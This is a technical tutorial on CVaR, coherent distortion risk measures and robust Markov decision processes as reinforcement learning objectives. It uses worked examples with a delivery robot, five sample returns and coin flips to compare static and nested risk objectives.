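# CVaR and coherent distortion risk measures as reinforcement learning objectives, and how they differ from minimax robustness

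## Markov decision processes, uncertainty and the worst-case approach

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a trading program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent is usually trained to maximize its average total reward, but an average can hide rare disasters, and it can mislead when the environment at deployment differs from the one used in training. One broad remedy is a risk-averse objective, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. An example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. CVaR belongs to the coherent distortion risk measures, a family that weights outcomes by rank. The other remedy is a minimax objective, under which the agent seeks the behaviour that does best in the worst environment from a chosen set. Both use the same mathematical model of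 decisions over time.

### A robot with two routes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition model, which specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects those probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be random, and in the most general case it may depend on the whole history.

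A delivery robot at a depot can take one of two routes. It can cut across a loading yard in one step. With probability 95% it delivers the parcel and earns 20 points, and with probability 5% it gets stuck and loses 20 points for the rescue. It can also follow a footpath around the yard, which takes two steps and never fails. On that route, the robot earns 20 points at the end of the second step.

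Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the return of one episode is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return G is random because the path through the states is random. Many authors, including Grand-Clément (2026) in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use "return" to mean the average of G. The distinction matters here because a risk measure is applied to the whole distribution of G.

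The Q function, Q(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the policy might take there. The equation splits a long problem into one step plus the value of whatever follows. To find the best policy rather than assess a given one, let V(s′) be the largest Q(s′, a′) instead of the average.

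With γ = 0.9, the footpath is worth 20 points to a robot halfway along it, so Q(depot, long) = 0.9 × 20 = 18. For the yard, Q(depot, short) = 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18. An agent that maximises average return is therefore indifferent between the routes, even though the long route always returns 18, while the short one returns 20 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05.

For larger problems, value iteration starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 less than a tenth of the initial error remains after 22 sweeps. Grand-Clément proves that some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal from every starting state. Much of this convenience disappears when the transition model is uncertain.

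### Three sources of uncertainty

The robot's 5% chance of getting stuck is aleatoric uncertainty, meaning chance within a known model. Even if the designers know the figure exactly, they cannot know how the next trip will end, and collecting more data does not remove this uncertainty.

Now suppose the figure comes from 100 test crossings, five of which failed. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 2% or 9%. This is estimation error, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data does reduce it. After 10,000 crossings with the same failure rate, the standard error would be about 0.2 points.

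But if all 10,000 crossings took place in summer, they provide little information about ice. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this uncertainty about the deployment environment from estimation error, because more data from the training environment cannot resolve it. They use "model uncertainty" only for uncertainty about the deployment environment. In its broader sense, the term covers any uncertainty about which transition model holds, including estimation error.

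The distinctions matter because a remedy for one kind may not help with another. The robot's average returns depend on p, the true chance of getting stuck, as follows.

| Chance of getting stuck | Short route, average return | Long route, average return |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.2 | 18 |
| 5% | 18 | 18 |
| 10% | 16 | 18 |

If p is uncertain, it is unclear which row applies. Even when the model is known, outcomes vary by chance, which the averages do not show. On the short route, outcomes range from −20 to 20 in every row.

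### The robust MDP

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of models that the designer considers plausible. It judges each policy π by its average return under the worst of them:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[G | π, P].

Researchers often picture this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, then picks the model. If the robot's set contains every p from 2% to 10%, the short route guarantees an average of only 16, so the long route is better, with 18.

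A robust MDP in this standard form still evaluates a policy by its average return, taken under the worst model in the set. Suppose the designers know that p is exactly 4%. The set then contains only one model, and the robust solution is the short route, which averages 18.4 even though one trip in 25 ends at −20. The method protects against having the wrong model but not against bad luck under the right one.

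When data are available, a natural choice for the uncertainty set is every model within some distance of the observed frequencies, with a wider margin for transitions that the data rarely contain. If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy's true average return is no lower than its computed worst-case value.

There is no such method for changes in the environment after training, so someone has to judge how large the set should be. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a set that is too small leaves out changes the agent will meet, while one that is too large makes the agent prepare for unrealistic cases and behave too cautiously.

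### Rectangularity

The robust problem has a Bellman equation only if the set of models is rectangular. The ordinary equation works because an agent's choice of action in one state does not restrict its choice in another, so the maximisation splits into one small problem per state. Rectangularity gives the set of models the same property, since the worst transition probabilities out of one state can be combined with the worst out of any other and the result is still a model in the set.

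For a fixed policy, finding the worst case is then itself an MDP, as Grand-Clément shows. Its states are the original ones, its "actions" are the permitted transition probabilities, and its rewards carry the opposite sign. All the standard theory applies to it. In the strictest version, (s, a)-rectangularity, the worst case is separate for every pair of state and action, and the robust Bellman equation is

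V(s) = max over a of min over P(· | s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

The looser s-rectangularity requires independence only between states, so uncertainty about different actions in the same state may be linked. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), such links are common in practice.

The difference can change the best policy. Suppose the robot is in a lobby with two doors, one leading to a parcel worth one point and the other to an empty cupboard, and does not know which is which. After each visit it returns to the lobby. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, in the worst case both doors may lead to empty cupboards, so every policy earns nothing. Under s-rectangularity, exactly one door leads to a parcel, so a robot that always picks the same door may get nothing, while one that tosses a coin gets a parcel on half its visits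 on average, whichever door is the good one. At γ = 0.9, with each point arriving one step after the choice of door, the coin-toss policy has an expected discounted return of 2.37.

If the good door in this example never changes, the robot can pick a door by coin toss, see what is behind it, and choose correctly from then on. That policy has a value of 4.29, but a Bellman equation over the current state alone cannot find it. The equation becomes valid if the set of models is also convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. One such mixture is a model in which each door is good half the time at random. Under that model, the robot learns nothing from a first visit, so the most it can guarantee is 2.37. Wang and colleagues find more generally that Bellman equations tend to fail where the agent could benefit from learning which model it faces. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, convexity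 is unnecessary.

A drawback of rectangularity is that it can admit combinations of transition probabilities that nobody believes in. Suppose a market blocks either the yard or a bridge further on, but never both, and the blocked place stops the robot 10% of the time. A route through both places fails 10% of the time under either model. The smallest rectangular set that contains these two models also contains a model in which both places are blocked, and the route then fails 19% of the time.

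Solving the problem with the realistic set is computationally hard in general. Even assessing one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on tours of a network. A policy earns a point whenever it is at its starting place, so the worst model is the one that brings it back as rarely as possible. Computing the policy's value under that model determines whether the network has a round trip through every place exactly once, which is a well-known hard problem. The set in this proof is convex, so convexity alone does not make the problem easy. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with establishing the hardness result in 2013.

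The problem is hard even for small sets of models. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows this with only two. The first construction is a chain of forks, each with a whole-number weight. Under one model, turning left reduces the return by the fork's weight and turning right has no effect; under the other, the reverse holds. A policy without randomness therefore sorts the weights into two piles, and its worst-case return is minus the total of the heavier pile. Finding the best such policy would settle whether the weights can be split into two piles with equal totals, which is another classic hard problem. Tossing a coin at every fork would get around this construction, so Li gives a second one in which randomising is itself penalised, and the problem remains NP-hard. Evaluating a given policy is easy because there are only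 two models to check, but searching for the best one is hard. Gradient methods reach the best policy in an ordinary MDP, but here they can stop at a local optimum.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets are the only ones for which the Bellman approach works whatever the rewards. Some other sets work when the reward does not depend on the next state, but each gives the same answers as a rectangular set. Li points to a different formulation, in which Nature picks the model step by step as events unfold and Bellman equations hold without assuming rectangularity. This makes the adversary stronger. If it can respond to the current state at every step, the effect is the same as enlarging the set to a rectangular one.

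### Where risk aversion starts

Minimax needs only a set of models, without probabilities for them, whereas a risk measure needs a probability distribution to turn a random outcome into a single number. When p is known to be 4%, the robust MDP sends the robot across the yard for an average of 18.4. An objective that averages the worst 5% of trips favours the footpath, which it scores at 18, over the yard, which it scores at −12. The distribution can also range over models instead of trips, and Queeney and Benosman argue that this describes model uncertainty more informatively than a set does. Someone has to supply the probabilities, and for conditions that nobody has observed, they are as much a matter of judgement as the edge of an uncertainty set.

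## Choosing a risk measure: coherence, CVaR and distortion functions

A risk-averse agent picks the policy whose random outcome Z has the highest score ρ(Z) under the chosen risk measure ρ. The mean and the worst possible outcome are both risk measures, and *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) points out the drawbacks of each. Passengers would not be happy with a self-driving car that avoids crashes only on average, and a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive. Many risk measures lie between these extremes, but some produce choices that make no sense.

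Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a financial risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, survey the large theory that grew out of that paper. Majumdar and Pavone argue that a risk measure for robots needs the same four properties and two more. They state the properties for costs, so some of the inequalities change direction for rewards.

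### What the axioms rule out

Monotonicity requires that if Z is at least as high as Z′ in every possible outcome, then ρ(Z) ≥ ρ(Z′). The mean minus the variance, a popular measure in robotics, violates this. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely disturbances. Restated in terms of rewards, controller A earns 4, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the disturbance, and controller B earns 3, 3, 2 or 1. A is never worse than B. But A has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, for a score of 1.25, while B has a mean of 2.25 and a variance of 0.69, for a score of 1.56. A robot with this objective would choose B, because losing a point in the best case lowers the variance more than it lowers the mean.

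Translation invariance means that ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for any fixed amount c. An agent that maximises the average square root of its return, for example, violates this property. It would take a guaranteed 30 points over an even chance of 0 or 100, but if both options came with 100 extra points, it would take the gamble. That may be reasonable for a person who has become richer, but it also means that adding a constant to the return for convenience can change the policy.

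Positive homogeneity means that ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for any β ≥ 0, so switching from euros to cents multiplies every score by 100 and doesn't change the ranking. The mean minus the variance fails here too, because multiplying returns by β multiplies their variance by β². (It does satisfy translation invariance, because adding a constant shifts the mean and leaves the variance unchanged, although Majumdar and Pavone's table of measures lists it as failing that property.) If a measure satisfies both translation invariance and positive homogeneity, a guaranteed return of c scores c, so ρ(Z) is the guaranteed return that the agent would accept in place of Z.

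Concavity is the property that rewards diversification. For any λ between 0 and 1,

ρ(λZ + (1 − λ)Z′) ≥ λρ(Z) + (1 − λ)ρ(Z′).

The left-hand side is the score from splitting a stake between two ventures that both go ahead, not from tossing a coin to pick one. For costs, the inequality is reversed and the property is convexity. With positive homogeneity, concavity implies ρ(Z + Z′) ≥ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so running two activities together never scores less than the sum of their separate scores. Majumdar and Pavone are less sure that this property suits low-level control. A humanoid robot may have to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, and since it cannot do one task without the other, it is unclear what diversifying between them would mean.

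These four properties make a measure coherent. Comonotonic additivity, one of two axioms that Majumdar and Pavone add, concerns outcomes that never move in opposite directions. If two robots both do badly whenever the floor is wet, neither is a hedge against the other, so the axiom requires ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Some coherent measures violate this axiom, including one that subtracts a multiple of the standard semideviation (the typical size of shortfalls below the mean) from the mean.

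The remaining axiom, law invariance, requires the score to depend only on the probabilities of the returns, not on the circumstances that produce them. The average return on icy days satisfies every axiom except this one. It would give different scores to two routes with identical distributions of returns if one went badly on ice and the other in heavy rain.

### Value-at-risk and diversification

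Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the outcome. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) defines it for rewards as the largest z for which the probability of a return below z is at most α. Requiring VaR to be at least zero is therefore the same as requiring the probability of a negative return to be at most α, a condition engineers call a chance constraint.

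VaR satisfies every axiom except concavity. The delivery robot in the earlier example has a 4% chance of getting stuck in the yard and losing 20 points instead of earning 20. Its VaR at level 5% is 20, because the probability of getting stuck is below 5%. If two robots instead cross independently, each with half the load, each earns 10 or loses 10. The total is 20 if both get through, 0 if one gets stuck and −20 if both do. Splitting the load cuts the probability of losing 20 points from 4% to 0.16%, but VaR falls from 20 to 0, because the chance that at least one robot gets stuck is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which exceeds 5%. CVaR at the same level rises from −12 to −0.64.

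Heath, in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, warned that VaR can discourage diversification in finance and does not allow a firm to divide its risk limits among its activities. VaR also does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. Majumdar and Pavone compare an option that returns −1, −2 or −3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, to one that returns −1, −1.99 or −10 billion with the same probabilities. At level 0.3, the VaR of the first is −2 and that of the second is −1.99, so the catastrophic option ranks higher under VaR.

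According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014.

### Three formulas for CVaR

CVaR at level α is the average of the quantiles up to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du.

The quantile function F⁻¹(u) is the return at rank u, where ranks run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. For example, five equally likely returns of −20, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have a mean of 1.6. The worst 40% consists of −20 and 4, so CVaR at level 0.4 is their average, −8. At level 0.3, the worst 30% includes all of the probability of −20 and half that of 4, so CVaR is (0.2 × (−20) + 0.1 × 4)/0.3 = −12.

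Splitting outcomes in this way matters because the common shorthand for CVaR, the average of all returns no higher than VaR, is correct for continuous distributions but can fail for discrete ones. For a single robot in the yard, VaR at level 5% is 20, which is also the highest possible return, so the shorthand averages every return and gives 18.4 instead of −12. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) assumed continuous distributions for simplicity. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the definition to cover finite samples and lists of scenarios, and CVaR remains coherent there.

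The 1999 paper's main contribution is a formula that gives CVaR without first finding the quantile. For rewards it reads

CVaR_α(Z) = sup over z of { z − E[(z − Z)₊]/α },

where (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. One picks a target z, and then subtracts the average shortfall below the target, multiplied by 1/α. Raising z slightly adds that amount to the first term, and increases the penalty by P(Z < z)/α times as much. It therefore pays to raise z as long as the probability of falling short is below α, so the best target is VaR.

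For the five returns at α = 0.4, a target of 0 gives 0 − 4/0.4 = −10. A target of 4 gives 4 − 4.8/0.4 = −8, a target of 6 gives 6 − 5.6/0.4 = −8, and a target of 8 gives −9. Every target from 4 to 6 is optimal, because exactly 40% of the probability lies below any point between them.

The formula is useful in practice because choosing a policy and choosing z are both maximisations, so an optimiser can do them together. In portfolio problems, where the return is linear in the holdings, Rockafellar and Uryasev show that a finite sample turns the task into a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. VaR is much harder to optimise from scenarios because it can have many local optima.

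CVaR is also a worst-case average. Let the outcomes x₁, x₂, … have probabilities q₁, q₂, …, and let an adversary replace these with new probabilities ξ₁, ξ₂, …, subject to a cap:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ ξᵢxᵢ, where ξᵢ ≤ qᵢ/α and Σ ξᵢ = 1.

In the example, the cap on the probability of −20 is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The adversary therefore puts probability 0.5 on −20 and the rest on 4. The average is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 4 = −8, as before.

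The two optimisations have the same optimal value. For any target z, Z is at least z − (z − Z)₊. The cap on ξ limits the average shortfall under ξ to 1/α times its original average, so the average of Z under any permitted ξ is at least z − E[(z − Z)₊]/α. This bound holds with equality when z is VaR and the adversary gives as much weight as the cap allows to each outcome, starting with the worst.

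### The risk envelope

Every coherent risk measure has such a worst-case form:

ρ(Z) = min over p in 𝒰 of E_p[Z].

Here 𝒰 is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope. Artzner and colleagues describe this result as the universality of scenario-based methods. It follows from the axioms, at least when there are finitely many outcomes. A concave, positively homogeneous function is the minimum of a family of linear functions, which here are weighted sums of the returns in each outcome. Monotonicity keeps the weights from being negative, since otherwise a better return in some outcome could lower the score. Translation invariance makes the weights add up to one, so they are probabilities.

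The mean's envelope contains only the reference distribution, while the worst-case measure's envelope contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. CVaR moves from the mean to the worst case as α falls from 1 to 0. Majumdar and Pavone therefore describe coherent measures as robust to uncertainty about the distribution.

### Distortion functions

A distortion risk measure weights outcomes by rank. Its distortion function g is non-decreasing, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, and g(u) is the total weight on the worst fraction u of outcomes. For rewards, the measure is

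ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) dg(u).

If g is differentiable, g′(u) is the weight at rank u. Queeney and Benosman define the measure for costs, with 1 − g(1 − u) in place of g(u), and obtain the reward version as −ρ(−Z). Changing the sign reverses the ranks, which cancels the reversal in their definition, so the same g appears in the reward formula.

Any distortion measure satisfies law invariance and comonotonic additivity. The weights depend only on ranks, and two outcomes that rise and fall together have the same ranking, so the same weights apply to both and to their sum. In *Distortion Risk Measures*, Amarante and Liebrich define the class by these two axioms and give further axioms that single out CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. Majumdar and Pavone reserve the term "distortion risk metric" for measures that satisfy all six axioms, whereas most authors also count VaR as a distortion measure.

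With n equally likely returns in ascending order, the weight on the i-th is

wᵢ = g(i/n) − g((i − 1)/n).

For the five returns, these weights give the following scores. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Risk measure | g(u), for u > 0 | Weights on −20, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | u | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.75) | 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 | −6.1 |
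| CVaR, α = 0.4 | min(u/0.4, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | −8 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −20 |

The Wang transform comes from insurance pricing. It converts each rank to a position on the normal curve, shifts that position by η, and converts back. The resulting score is the mean at η = 0 and becomes more cautious as η increases. If the outcome is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the score is m − ηs. At η = 0.75, this equals CVaR at a level of about 0.53. For skewed outcomes, the matching CVaR level is not fixed.

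When the five returns are a sample from a larger distribution, the weighted sum is an estimate that converges to the true value as n grows. A small sample limits how much an estimate can emphasize the worst outcomes. With n = 5, CVaR at any level of 0.2 or below puts all its weight on the worst return, so the estimates for α = 0.2 and α = 0.01 are identical. Queeney and Benosman use five samples and η = 0.75 in their experiments, which gives every sample some weight.

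CVaR and the Wang transform also differ in how much weight they can give very rare outcomes. CVaR at level 0.4 multiplies a probability by at most 2.5, but the Wang transform's multiplier has no upper limit. With η = 0.75, the worst 1% of outcomes receives 5.7 times its probability, the worst 0.1% receives 9.6 times, and the worst one in a million about 31 times. *Coherent risk measures and uniform integrability* (2024) shows that a coherent distortion measure gives a finite score to every outcome with a finite mean exactly when the slope of g is bounded. The slope of CVaR's g never exceeds 1/α, while that of the Wang transform grows without limit near rank zero, so some outcomes with a finite mean have a Wang score of minus infinity. This cannot happen to a discounted return when the reward at each step is bounded.

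### Why g has to be concave

*Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance* (Wirch and Hardy, 2006) proves that a distortion measure is coherent if and only if g is concave. Concavity means that each rank gets at least as much weight as any better rank.

To see why g must be concave, suppose it is not. Then some slice of ranks has more weight than an equally wide slice of slightly worse ranks. Let one policy earn a in one state of the world and b in another, where a < b, with a in the worse slice and b in the better one. Let a second policy earn the same returns with the two states swapped. Both policies have the same distribution of returns and hence the same score. Splitting a stake equally between them earns (a + b)/2 in both states. This lowers the return with more weight from b to (a + b)/2 and raises the return with less weight by the same amount, so the split scores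 lower than either policy, which violates concavity.

VaR is an extreme case because its g jumps from 0 to 1, which puts all the weight on one rank. Suppose that rank is the second worst of the five, and two policies differ only in which of two states brings −20 and which brings 4. Both policies score 4. An equal split between them earns −8 in each of those states, so it scores −8.

Sufficiency follows from a theorem that Majumdar and Pavone cite, which states that every coherent distortion measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Each CVaR is coherent, and averaging preserves all the axioms. The theorem holds because any concave g is an average of functions of the form min(u/α, 1). With five equally likely returns, CVaR at level k/5 has a share of k(w_k − w_{k+1}), where w₆ = 0. These shares are all non-negative exactly when the weights never increase from worse ranks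 to better ones. For the Wang transform at η = 0.75, the rounded shares are as follows.

| Level α | CVaR of the five returns | Share in the Wang transform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −20 | 23.7% |
| 0.4 | −8 | 15.0% |
| 0.6 | −3.3 | 14.9% |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 27.9% |

Their weighted average is −6.1, which is the Wang score. So the Wang transform puts a lot of weight on both the single worst outcome and the ordinary mean.

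When g is concave, the risk envelope consists of every distribution that gives each event a probability of at most g(p), where p is the event's original probability. Under the Wang transform, no single return in the example can have a probability above 0.46, and no two can have a combined probability above 0.69. For CVaR, this rule reduces to multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/α.

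Spectral risk measures are coherent distortion risk measures written in different notation. A spectral measure averages the quantiles using a weight function that is non-negative, integrates to one, and never gives better quantiles more weight than worse ones. This weight function is the derivative g′ of a concave distortion function g. The worst-case measure needs a separate convention because its g jumps at zero, and no ordinary weight function can put all its weight on a single point.

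The link between concavity and coherence extends beyond simple rank weights. *Orlicz-Lorentz premia and Distortion Haezendonck-Goovaerts risk measures* (2025) combines distortion functions with the Haezendonck-Goovaerts measures, a family from actuarial mathematics that includes CVaR, and proves that the combined measures are coherent whenever g is concave.

Wirch and Hardy's second result distinguishes CVaR from the Wang transform. One outcome dominates another in the second-order sense if every risk-averse maximiser of expected utility would rank it at least as high. A measure gives the dominating outcome a strictly higher score in every such case only if g is strictly concave, with no straight segments. CVaR's g consists of two straight segments, so CVaR depends only on the mean return in the tail, not on how returns vary within the tail or on the returns above it. Replacing −20 and 4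 in the example with −8 and −8 removes the disaster and keeps the mean the same. CVaR stays at −8, while the Wang score rises from −6.1 to −3.2. Replacing the top return of 10 with 1,000 also leaves CVaR unchanged.

Even when the distortion function is concave, a lower correlation can score worse. *Coherent distortion risk measures*, a paper in the actuarial literature, describes this as a pitfall. For example, two robots might each earn 0, 1, 2 or 3 points with equal probability. In one warehouse their earnings pair up as (0, 0), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), for totals of 0, 4, 4 and 4. In another they pair up as (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 2), for totals of 1, 1, 5 and 5. The first warehouse has the lower covariance (0.25 against 0.75) but also the lower, and therefore worse, CVaR at level 0.25 (0 against 1). This happens because CVaR at this level depends only on the worst quarter of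 outcomes, whereas covariance depends on all of them.

### Entropic measures

The entropic risk measure, popular in risk-averse control, is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)],

where a larger β > 0 means more caution. It is monotone, translation-invariant, law-invariant and concave, but not positively homogeneous. At β = 0.1, the five returns score −6.3. If every return doubles, the score falls to −24.1, almost four times as low. Someone who changes the unit of reward therefore also changes the agent's attitude to risk, unless they adjust β to match.

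Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) removes this dependence by choosing β as part of the formula. Hau and colleagues give it for rewards as

EVaR_α(Z) = sup over β > 0 of −(1/β) log( E[exp(−βZ)]/α ).

EVaR's envelope contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) from the reference distribution is at most −log α. EVaR is coherent because it is the worst average over a fixed set of distributions. It is more cautious than CVaR at the same level. For the five returns at α = 0.4, EVaR is about −15.4, because the adversary can raise the probability of −20 to roughly 83%, compared with at most 50% under CVaR.

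EVaR is not a distortion measure, since it lacks comonotonic additivity. For example, if one task earns 0, 1 and 1 in three equally likely outcomes and another earns 0, 0 and 1, their earnings never move in opposite directions. At α = 0.5, EVaR is 0.104 and 0 for the two tasks but 0.132 for their sum. CVaR at the same level is 1/3 and 0 for the tasks and 1/3 for their sum. Under EVaR, the worst reweighting depends on the sizes of the returns as well as their order, so no rank weights can reproduce EVaR.

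### What speaks for each choice

If returns are close to normally distributed, the choice of risk measure often matters little. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) prove that when losses are normally distributed, minimising a portfolio's VaR, CVaR or variance produces the same portfolio, provided that α is at most 0.5 and the required expected return is a binding constraint. The measures diverge when returns are skewed, as they are for a robot that usually succeeds but occasionally wrecks itself.

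The mean is adequate when the distribution has no long tail of bad outcomes. Majumdar and Pavone accept the worst case as a risk measure for narrow tasks such as keeping a robot on a planned trajectory. VaR, or a chance constraint, fits yes-or-no events such as collisions, but is a poor choice when their severity varies.

CVaR's level is easy to interpret, so a safety team can discuss whether the worst 5% or 1% of trips should count. Its target formula makes it easy to optimise, and the cap of 1/α limits the influence of any single rare outcome. But at α = 0.05, only the worst 50 of 1,000 episodes determine the estimate, and an agent has no incentive to improve the other 950 as long as they stay out of the tail.

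The Wang transform uses every episode and distinguishes bad outcomes from very bad ones within the tail. But its parameter is harder to explain when returns are not normal, and it weights the rarest outcomes so heavily that estimates depend on events a sample may contain once or not at all. EVaR has the same weakness with rare events, but it is a more natural choice when the designer wants to limit how far the whole distribution can shift.

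Majumdar and Pavone suggest that designers could also infer a risk measure from the choices people make in the same task, and describe first steps towards doing so with coherent measures. Such a measure would reflect people's mistakes about rare events as well as their preferences.

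## Choosing what the risk measure applies to: returns, single steps or transition models

A risk measure can apply to any random quantity, and a Markov decision process contains several. Designers can apply the measure to the return of a whole episode, or at each step to the value of the next state. If they do not know the transition model, they can apply it to a policy's average return, which varies across the plausible models. This choice can change which policy is best, even with the same measure at the same risk level.

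### Four objectives

Suppose first that the designers know the transition model P. Static return risk applies the risk measure ρ once, to the whole return:

max over π of ρ(G | π, P).

Nested return risk applies ρ again at every step, to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = max over a of ρ over s′ of [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

where s′ has the probabilities P(· | s, a).

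If the model is uncertain, let ν be a probability distribution over transition models, based on data or judgement. Static model risk averages over chance within each model and then applies ρ to those averages:

max over π of ρ over P of E[G | π, P].

Nested model risk does this one step at a time:

V(s) = max over a of ρ over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

In the last two formulas, P is random, with distribution ν. If the uncertainty about different actions in a state is linked, the maximum in the nested formula has to include random choices of action, as it does for s-rectangular sets.

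| Objective | What ρ reweights | Protects against | Does not address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static return risk | Whole episodes | Rare disastrous episodes | A wrong model |
| Nested return risk | Next states, at every step | Bad luck from each state onwards | A wrong model |
| Static model risk | Models | A low average return under some plausible models | Bad luck within a model |
| Nested model risk | Models, at every step | Unfavourable transition probabilities at each step | Bad luck within a model |

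A single crossing of the loading yard shows how return objectives and model objectives differ. With a known 4% chance of getting stuck, CVaR at level 0.05 was −12 when applied to returns. When applied to models, it equals the average return, 18.4, because there is only one model. If the designers instead consider chances of 2% and 10% equally likely, CVaR over models is 16, the average return under the 10% model, even though one trip in ten under that model ends at −20.

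Designers can also draw a model for each episode, simulate the episode in that model, and apply a static risk measure to the resulting returns. The robot gets stuck in 6% of these episodes, so CVaR at level 0.05 is −20. This approach covers both uncertainty about the model and randomness within an episode, but a single level α sets the aversion to both.

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that static model risk includes several established problems. It is the robust MDP when ρ is the worst case, the multi-model MDP when ρ is the mean, and percentile optimisation when ρ is VaR. Percentile optimisation maximises the average return that a policy reaches with a given probability, say 95%, over the models.

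The return objectives have some tolerance for model error. *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems* (Shao, Gupta and Haskell, 2022) gives conditions under which a small error in the model changes the optimal value of nested return risk only slightly. The main condition is that costs, transition probabilities and available actions vary continuously with the model's parameters. The result gives no guarantee if the deployment environment differs greatly from the assumed one.

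### Two coins

If two fair coin flips each pay 0 or 1 point, without discounting, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so its mean is 1. The worst half of the outcomes contains all the probability of 0 and half the probability of 1, so static CVaR at level 0.5, the average over that half, is 0.5.

Nested CVaR at level 0.5 works backwards from the second coin. The worst half of that coin's outcomes yields 0, so its value is 0 whatever the first coin shows. The worst half of the first coin's outcomes also yields 0, so the nested CVaR is 0. Because nesting takes the worst half of the worst half, it gives a value that static CVaR reaches only at level 0.25 or below.

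Under static CVaR, the adversary in the worst-case formula can multiply the probability of any sequence of events by at most 1/α, whereas under nested CVaR it can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every step, and so by up to (1/α)ⁿ over n steps. Nested CVaR at level α can therefore be as low as static CVaR at level αⁿ, but no lower.

| Number of coins | Mean | Static CVaR, α = 0.5 | Nested CVaR, α = 0.5 |
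|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 46.0 | 0 |

With more coins, good and bad luck increasingly cancel out, so the gap between the mean and static CVaR grows roughly with the square root of the number of coins. Nested CVaR doesn't reflect this cancellation. Its score for independent coins is the sum of their separate scores, so its gap from the mean grows in proportion to the number of coins.

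A per-step level of 0.05 is therefore much more cautious than the same level applied to a whole episode. For 100 coins, static CVaR at level 0.05 is about 39.7, and nested CVaR gives the same score at a per-step level of about 0.83. For two coins, the matching per-step level is 0.5 or lower, so no single conversion works for every horizon.

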